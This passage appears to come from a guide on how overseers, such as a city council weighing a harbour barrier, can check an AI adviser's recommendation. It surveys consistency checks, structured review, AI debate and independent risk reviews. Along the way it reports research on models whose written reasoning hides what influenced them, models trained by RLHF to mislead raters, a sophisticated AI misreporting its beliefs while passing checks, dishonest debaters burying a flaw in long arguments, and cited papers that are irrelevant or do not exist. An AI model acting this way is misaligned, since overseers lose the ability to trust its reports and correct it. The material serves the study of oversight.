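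The legal test is the closest to a recommendation. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Hardly anyone would defend that pair of decisions, even though people disagree about who deserves bail.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

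Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared models' consistency with their later accuracy. They used ten checks and scored them all with an arbitrage measure, which is the profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the model's probabilities in a certain kind of prediction market. If a model gives an event the chance a and its opposite the chance b, the measure is

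−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The score is zero when a and b add up to one. For the council's 70% and 40%, it is 0.011, just above the researchers' failure threshold of 0.01. Chances of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their score is 0.057 because a ten-point error near 0% or 100% changes the odds far more than one near the middle.

Models that contradicted themselves more also tended to have worse Brier scores. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. On questions drawn from news articles, it was 0.71 for the conditional check but −0.36 for negation. All ten checks together had a correlation of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions, slightly better than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. The study covered only a few models, and part of the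 correlation arises because better models do better at everything. The results could help the council choose between AI systems, but they are weaker evidence about whether one particular forecast is right.

### What newer models score

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

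An adviser's consistency can depend heavily on how the questions are asked. GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less consistent when the requester mentioned having had coffee that morning. A remark that the requester's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects. When the model answered all 14 questions in one conversation, its contradictions almost disappeared. An overseer who asks everything at once may therefore miss contradictions that separate conversations would reveal. Repeating each question would not have helped much, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

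Andrews and Sarkar also asked about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, where nobody can check the answers yet. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, three to four times the next-day figure.

Results from other tests are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on simple rules, such as the rule that a narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. But Yuan and colleagues found large contradictions in forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. Its separate probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, based on the average squared error.

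### Stated beliefs and actual choices

An AI's probabilities could be perfectly consistent with one another and still have little to do with its recommendations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this on four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The model gave the probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation with the same evidence, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

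The first test is whether a model's choice carries information that its stated probability left out. Take all the patients to whom a model gave a 30% chance of illness. If the ones it chose to diagnose turn out to be ill more often than the others, its choices used information missing from the 30%. This happened for every model on every task, though the choices added little for the stronger models. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4.

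The second test checks whether the model's choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly did not in only one. Neither test requires an assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. But Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could pass both while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

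The council has no set of 200 barriers with known outcomes, but it can try a simpler check. In a new conversation, it could ask the AI whether a shipping firm should pay €4 million now for a berth outside the barrier. The berth would save the firm €10 million if closures become frequent and nothing otherwise. If the chance of frequent closures is 70%, the berth is worth €7 million on average. If the AI advises against buying and gives no other reason, such as the firm's lack of cash, its advice implies a chance below 40%.

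### Challenging an evaluator without an answer key

Sometimes an AI must sort cases, for example by deciding which of 500 past projects are comparable to the barrier. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) describes the No-Data Algorithm, which tests an evaluator's claim to know the correct labels when nobody has labelled examples.

The method needs a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. For the council, these might be whether a project stands in tidal water, has moving gates and cost more than €100 million. For each project, the AI has to produce a second one that it says deserves the same label for the same reasons. A verifier then picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether parts of the second project match parts of the first on every criterion, and the other checks whether the two projects have the same overall pattern of answers. A bluffing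 AI might prepare for one challenge but, de Wynter argues, not for both. De Wynter puts its chance of escaping detection at one in four per round, or one in 64 after three rounds.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. With a rubric it could apply, it passed the challenges about 87% of the time, and its labels matched those of native speakers in 76% of cases. With a rubric it couldn't apply, those figures fell to about 1% and 52%.

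Passing is much weaker evidence than the one-in-64 figure suggests. In an experiment with strings of ones and zeros, a simple program passed every challenge but labelled only 62% of the items correctly. Both challenges only compare two items on the criteria, so they don't test whether the final label is correct. The guarantee also assumes that the criteria, together with a rule for combining them, fully determine the right answer. The council can write such criteria for sorting past projects, but nobody has a complete list for "build now or wait". If it invents one, the guarantee covers only whether the adviser's answers agree with that list.

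### Consistent and still wrong

An adviser's probabilities can all be wrong even if they fit together, as correct ones must. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster would never lose to a Dutch book. An adviser who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. More realistically, an AI that assumes half the true rise in sea level could give figures for tides, closures and flood damage that agree with one another but are all too low. Andrews points out that consistent aims can also be bad.

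Training a model to pass the checks makes a pass less informative. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove one chosen kind of contradiction. This reduced contradictions of that kind, but did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve accuracy. The correlation between consistency and accuracy came from models not trained on these checks, and it may disappear once developers train for them.

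Training for accuracy seems to carry over better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model whose developers rewarded it for forecasting real outcomes. Its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, although it got worse at negation. The council can protect its own checks by writing new questions about the harbour and not showing them to the AI before the test. A second AI could also cross-examine the first for contradictions.

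### Which contradictions should change the council's mind

Almost any adviser will contradict itself somewhere if the council asks enough questions. A contradiction matters most when the recommendation depends on which answer is right. Suppose building now is better than waiting if the chance of frequent closures is above 50%. If the AI's answers imply 70% in one place and 60% in another, they contradict each other, but building now is better either way. If another set of answers implies 45%, the council can no longer tell from the AI's forecasts whether to build now or wait.

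The council should first repeat each question in the same words. If the answers to one question range from 60% to 75%, a ten-point gap between two related questions may be due to chance, and an average of several answers will be more useful than any one of them. A gap that persists across repeats is more likely to come from the AI's assumptions.

The recommendation itself needs checks like the one on bail. If the AI advises building now when the expected sea-level rise is 30 centimetres but waiting when it is 50, with everything else the same, it should be able to explain why. There could be a good reason, such as a higher sea requiring a design that isn't ready yet. A recommendation is harder to justify if it changes when the council lists "wait" before "build", or mentions that the mayor prefers to wait. The council should then give the recommendation little weight, even if the probabilities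 behind it are all consistent with one another.

For other contradictions, the reasons behind the answers may show which one to change. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts. A mathematical adjustment removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 3%. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast left some contradictions but improved the score by 9%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was again about 3%. In the barrier case, the AI may have reached 70% by assuming that the gates close at a lower tide than the engineers plan. The council could check this in the design documents.

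## Reviewing the reasoning behind a recommendation

An overseer can also judge a recommendation by how the adviser reached it. The council can read the AI's report on the barrier, look up its sources and ask whether the conclusion follows, without waiting until 2060. But the council consulted the AI because the AI knows more about tides, so the council may not recognise a bad argument about them.

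In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, judgments by people who assess experts (including those reflected in qualifications), signs of bias, and past records. Each has a counterpart when the expert is an AI, but some of these counterparts are much weaker evidence.

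### What a layperson can learn about an expert

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a layperson cannot check. But when two experts disagree, a layperson may still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence that the first has greater expertise. AI debate, in which two systems argue before a judge, uses the same idea. Goldman trusts quick, smooth replies much less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more about the subject. Language models reply smoothly on nearly every subject, so a smooth reply from an AI is almost no evidence of expertise.

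Agreement from other experts helps only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. Suppose an AI recommends building in 80% of the cases where building is right and in 40% of those where it is wrong. Its recommendation then doubles the odds that building is right. If a second AI agrees, the odds change by a further factor of

P(second agrees | first says build, building is right) / P(second agrees | first says build, building is wrong).

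If the second AI follows the first 90% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the factor is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. If it follows 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong, the factor is 1.5, and the two recommendations together triple the odds.

Bias is often easier for outsiders to detect. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI owns no shares, but its developer may have commercial interests, and its training may have rewarded answers that please the user.

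Exam results are a poorer guide to an AI's abilities than to a person's. A person who passes an engineering exam can usually do many things the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a drawing shows the wrong harbour, but an AI may pass without being able to do them.

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. Seed questions and forecasting contests can supply such a record for an AI, although the council still has to assume that the AI's performance on them carries over to the barrier decision.

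Goldman's conclusion was mixed, and some later philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that a layperson who tries to work out which of two conflicting experts to believe won't reliably end up with a better-justified judgement. But an overseer has one advantage over Goldman's layperson, because they can tell the adviser how to present its work.

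### Standards for sound reasoning

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on large choices, judge a decision separately from its result. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer list six requirements for a good decision in *Decision Quality* (2016): a suitable framing of the problem, real alternatives, reliable information, clear values, sound reasoning and commitment to act. They compare these to the links of a chain, since excellent information can't make up for a missing alternative. If the AI compared building now with waiting ten years but never considered raising the quays first, the council should send the advice back, however good the sea-level forecasts are.

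Intelligence agencies also have to judge reports on single events, and the truth may stay secret for decades. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the United States introduced common standards for its analysts. The current version, *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), requires them to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say why a judgement has changed since the last report. It also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance. The standards include accuracy, which a reviewer can't check by reading the report.

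A premortem is a way to find weaknesses that a plan's supporters have missed or kept quiet about. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each member separately writes down reasons for the failure, and the group then uses the lists to improve the plan. In an experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), people who did this for a university's flu-epidemic plan lost more confidence in it than people who simply criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident before, and the experiment couldn't show that the plan was bad.

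An AI can write twenty convincing stories about how any project could fail. The council should therefore also ask for twenty about how waiting could go wrong, then look for reasons that someone can investigate, such as a gate supplier with no spare capacity.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

People who form an overall opinion early tend to read later evidence as supporting it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes the mediating assessments protocol to prevent this. The decision-makers first list the few questions that matter most. Different people then score each question separately on the evidence, preferably by comparison with similar cases. The group discusses the decision as a whole only after all the questions have been scored.

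The idea comes from structured job interviews, in which interviewers score traits one at a time. Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. This supports using the protocol on a barrier only indirectly, since employers make many similar hires and can see how each one turns out.

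The council has already heard the AI's recommendation, so it needs reviewers who haven't. It removes the recommendation from the AI's report and gives three engineers the remaining evidence. They score how strongly the evidence on each question favours building now, from 0 to 100, without seeing one another's scores. The results, again invented, might look like this:

| Question | What the AI's report offers | Scores |
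|---|---|---|
| How much flood damage would waiting cause? | Tide records and a damage survey | 65, 70, 75 |
| Can the city afford the likely cost? | An estimate of €4 billion, with no past projects | 20, 25, 30 |
| How much would closures hurt the port? | Ten years of shipping data | 45, 50, 55 |
| What could the city learn by waiting? | One paragraph, no figures | 20, 45, 60 |
| Could cheaper works protect the city meanwhile? | Nothing | None |

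The scores in the fourth row vary widely because the AI gave no figures and each engineer had to guess. Nobody could score the fifth question. The council can send both questions back to the AI before it discusses whether to build.

Taking one question at a time also makes it easier to find mistakes in the argument. Suppose the AI counts €200 million of flood damage over the next ten years as a cost of waiting. A barrier started today wouldn't open for nine years, so waiting would change hardly any of that damage. The council needs the figure for roughly years 9 to 19, which may well be higher because the sea will have risen. All three engineers missed this when they scored the first question, so their close agreement didn't reveal the mistake. The recommendation may still be right, even though the AI's argument for it was wrong.

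### How well such reviews work

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on what happens when people know they must justify their judgements. People thought more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. They had to know before forming an opinion that they would answer to someone, and that person had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reached the judgement than with the result. They also had to be unaware of that person's views, because otherwise they tended to say what the person wanted to hear.

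A later experiment complicates the case for focusing on process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for process, however, led people to share more useful knowledge. The accuracy of advice on the barrier will stay unknown for decades, so process may be all the council can ask about. But the result suggests that an adviser can follow a good process without giving the best forecasts.

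Reviewers also disagree about what good reasoning looks like. Marcoci and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 trained raters use the US intelligence standards to score 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, but averages across several raters were much better, and the researchers recommend at least three raters per report. A standard formula shows why. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

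kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.3, three raters reach 0.56 and six reach 0.72.

Doctors have similar trouble when they judge one another's decisions. Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked 14 experienced doctors to review the records of 111 patients who had died in hospital. Their ratings of whether better care could have prevented each death had a reliability of only 0.34. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026), two senior neurologists scored the same 11 AI-written answers about rare nerve and muscle diseases. They agreed well on whether a reader could trace the claims to published sources, with a rank correlation of 0.79. They hardly agreed at all on whether a non-specialist could safely act on the answer, which is much closer to the council's question.

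Even experts who agree may be judging how promising an idea sounds rather than how well it would work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea from an AI or a person, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

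The ideas were all about language models, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The experiment still shows that expert reviewers can overrate AI proposals in particular, and that they may discover this only when someone carries the proposals out. The council can't build a trial barrier, but it could pay an engineering firm to spend two months on the least certain part of the plan, such as the foundations, before accepting the AI's account of it.

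### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

An overseer can review the reasoning that many AI systems write out before they answer, but it may omit something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer, on average, when it left the hint out, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is complete.

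Both models are nearly two years old, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models needed to work through a hint in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had used it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation, such as the load on a gate, than about a simple influence, such as knowing that the mayor wants the barrier.

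Consistency checks can also test a stated reason. An AI might advise building because sea level is forecast to rise 40 centimetres. If it still advises building when the forecast is changed to 10 centimetres, but gives a new reason, the forecast rise probably didn't produce its original advice.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a test of this kind for another purpose. They planted 15 false statements in the evidence that an AI system used to answer medical questions. In 12 cases, the system gave the correct answer anyway. The researchers reasonably count this as a safety feature, but it also means that those answers did not depend on the evidence the system was given. In two cases, both about treatment, the system followed the false statement. For example, it accepted that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, when they are a standard treatment. In the remaining case, its answer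 mixed correct and false information. A reader who saw only the evidence and the answers would have had trouble telling which answers were based on the evidence.

### Answers that only look well supported

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell whether the answer to a difficult question is correct, this training can reward answers that only seem correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues found that people approved of a model's answers more often after the training, although the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems. The evaluators had three to ten minutes per question, so a council with more time might do better.

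Training an AI system to persuade can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI systems. The systems were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An overseer who judges a recommendation by the number of supporting facts may therefore favour the less accurate adviser.

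References can mislead a reviewer in the same way. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a paper for every medical claim, it gave 577 different identification numbers for PubMed, a database of medical research. Of these, 15% belonged to relevant papers, 79% belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, and the rest did not exist. A reviewer who looked up a number would usually have found a real paper, and might not have noticed that it was about something else.

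The study also tested AI systems as reviewers. The researchers had one model answer 36 clinical scenarios in three ways: from memory, with relevant texts to read, and with a database that linked medical facts to numbered papers. Only the answers that used the database gave references that a reader could check. Three AI judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) then scored how verifiable each answer was, from 1 to 5.

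| | From memory | With texts | With database | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges saw only the answers | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 | −0.09 |
| Judges also saw the citation data | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 | 0.89 |

Without the citation data, the judges gave high marks to answers with no checkable references, and their agreement was slightly worse than chance. Their scores may still have been close, since alpha, the measure of agreement, can be low when nearly every answer gets a high mark. The high average marks are more worrying than the low agreement, because they suggest that the judges were rating how well referenced an answer looked.

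The citation data listed which papers existed and whether they were relevant, so the second test mostly required the judges to read a report correctly. All three judges were also small or old models by the standards of 2026, and a newer model that can search PubMed could collect the data itself. Before anyone scores the AI's report, the council should likewise have a clerk or a separate program open every source and record whether it exists and whether it supports the claim.

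The second part of that check takes longer but matters more. In a sample of 200 claims from the database version, the summary of the cited paper directly supported only 53%. For almost all the others, the cited paper was on the right topic, but its summary did not state the claim.

### Agreeing for a different reason

AI companies now publish assessments of whether their own models could cause a catastrophe. Each is a one-off judgement, because it concerns new models and nobody can wait for the outcome. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It divides the argument into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several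 other kinds of misalignment.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

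The reviewers agreed mainly because of the models' limits. An overseer who recorded only the agreement would have missed that reason, which was the most important finding. Models become more capable every few months, so the conclusion may soon stop being true. It might have held for longer if the safeguards had been the main reason.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that a staff survey behind the claim had too few respondents, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

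Reviewers could also agree with the barrier advice for a different reason than the AI's. Suppose the council's engineers agree that the city should build now, but only because the old quays are failing, while the AI based its advice on a forecast of rapid sea-level rise. Their agreement doesn't support that forecast. If a contractor then finds a cheap way to repair the quays, the engineers' reason disappears, and the council is left with the AI's argument, which the engineers did not accept.

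The value of such a review also depends on what the reviewers saw and what they were free to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's next review of the August report covered the risks from automating research, and the evaluators had far more access for it. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, they again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can check little of the evidence from that investigation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic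 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

People outside the company now face Goldman's problem of deciding whom to trust with METR instead of Anthropic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra, who works with METR, also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. The council has fewer secrets to protect than an AI company, so it could publish the AI's full report, the questions it asked, the record of checked sources and each engineer's scores, and let a rival engineering firm look for anything the AI and the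 engineers missed.

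## Having AIs debate before a human judge

If no rival firm has time to attack the AI's report, the council could give the job to a second AI. In this procedure, called debate, one system would argue for building now and the other for waiting, and the councillors would decide which had made the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided, but an overseer can also use it to examine a single recommendation.

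### How a debate works

Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The AI that a human judge decides gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other loses.

Irving and his co-authors give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears the arguments about beaches and weather. Because each AI has a reason to raise the objection most likely to win first, a short exchange can stand in for a huge number of possible arguments.

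The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose an AI says there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them. But the opponent can ask how many are in each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. The opponent picks that half and asks again. After about 20 rounds, the two AIs disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

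In theory, a debate between two perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could settle far harder problems than a judge could by reading one side's proof. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them.

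The dishonest debater in that experiment couldn't falsify a pixel, so every debate ultimately rested on facts. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin is never revealed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the related question of whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are hard to fact-check.

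### Flaws that nobody can find

A more serious problem appeared when researchers tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says each range is empty. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor, which can take an impractically long time.

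The judge hears one debater say that every step is probably fine and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. An honest debater with a long, correct argument can face the same accusation. Checking steps at random helps only if there are many mistakes or few steps. If one of 500 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

Something similar could happen with the barrier. An AI that favours waiting might argue that the city will avoid serious floods for ten years, using hundreds of smaller claims about storm tracks, pumps and sections of quay. The other AI might have good reason to think the overall risk is higher, because similar harbours have flooded more often, but not know which section of quay the first AI has overrated.

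Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check in this way. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even when the expert can't write out a case for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge. The prover gets an initial reward that depends on how far the estimator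 agrees with its main claim. Beyond that, it gains points only by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part and says that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 90 points if the part is false. On average, the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both AIs.

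Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can hold the prover's average reward down in this way. For an honest prover to win, some AI of the kind being trained must also be able to answer all the smaller questions correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts have little effect on its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is fairly small.

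In one of their examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. An argument with 50 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 50, so even a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 50% chance of a false conclusion. The protocol would reject such an argument even if it were correct, because it can't tell correct arguments of this kind from false ones.

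The theorem also assumes that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that the human judgements at the last level are correct. Its limit on a dishonest prover's reward is an average over many questions, so a system trained successfully this way could still be wrong about the barrier. The computing power needed rises steeply with the number of parts at each level, q, because the formula contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors corrected it.

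### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about long texts. Later debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but the benefit was less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate after the debaters had practised against copies of themselves.

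Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers usually choose the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with people, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and the printing of human organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per round. The 507 participants were divided among five versions of the experiment, and roughly equal numbers began with the right and the wrong general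 belief about the topic.

In the basic version, people picked a statement, read a debate about it and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. The consultancy group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small, so the results need caution. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could be a return towards 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so those scores alone don't show that debate was better than consultancy.

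However, an earlier study suggests the same conclusion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant.

| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
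|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The final ten-point difference in the COVID-19 study was statistically significant. It came mostly from people with mainstream views, who did 15 points better after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance.

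Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Debate also left judges with a more realistic idea of how much they knew. The Brier score of their confidence, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always claiming to be 50% sure would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

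### Groups of judges

A council's accuracy depends partly on how it combines its members' verdicts. Carro and colleagues sorted their judges into groups after the fact and counted votes. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting.

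Other participants discussed the debate in small groups before giving a final answer. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This gives the council some reason to have its members write down their verdicts and confidence before they talk. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, so low confidence was also a useful warning.

### Judging compared with trusting the AI

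It is easy to do better than an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time. But the council's AI may be right far more often, and then the councillors could do worse by judging for themselves than by accepting its advice. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it and 73% for people who also read one argument for each answer.

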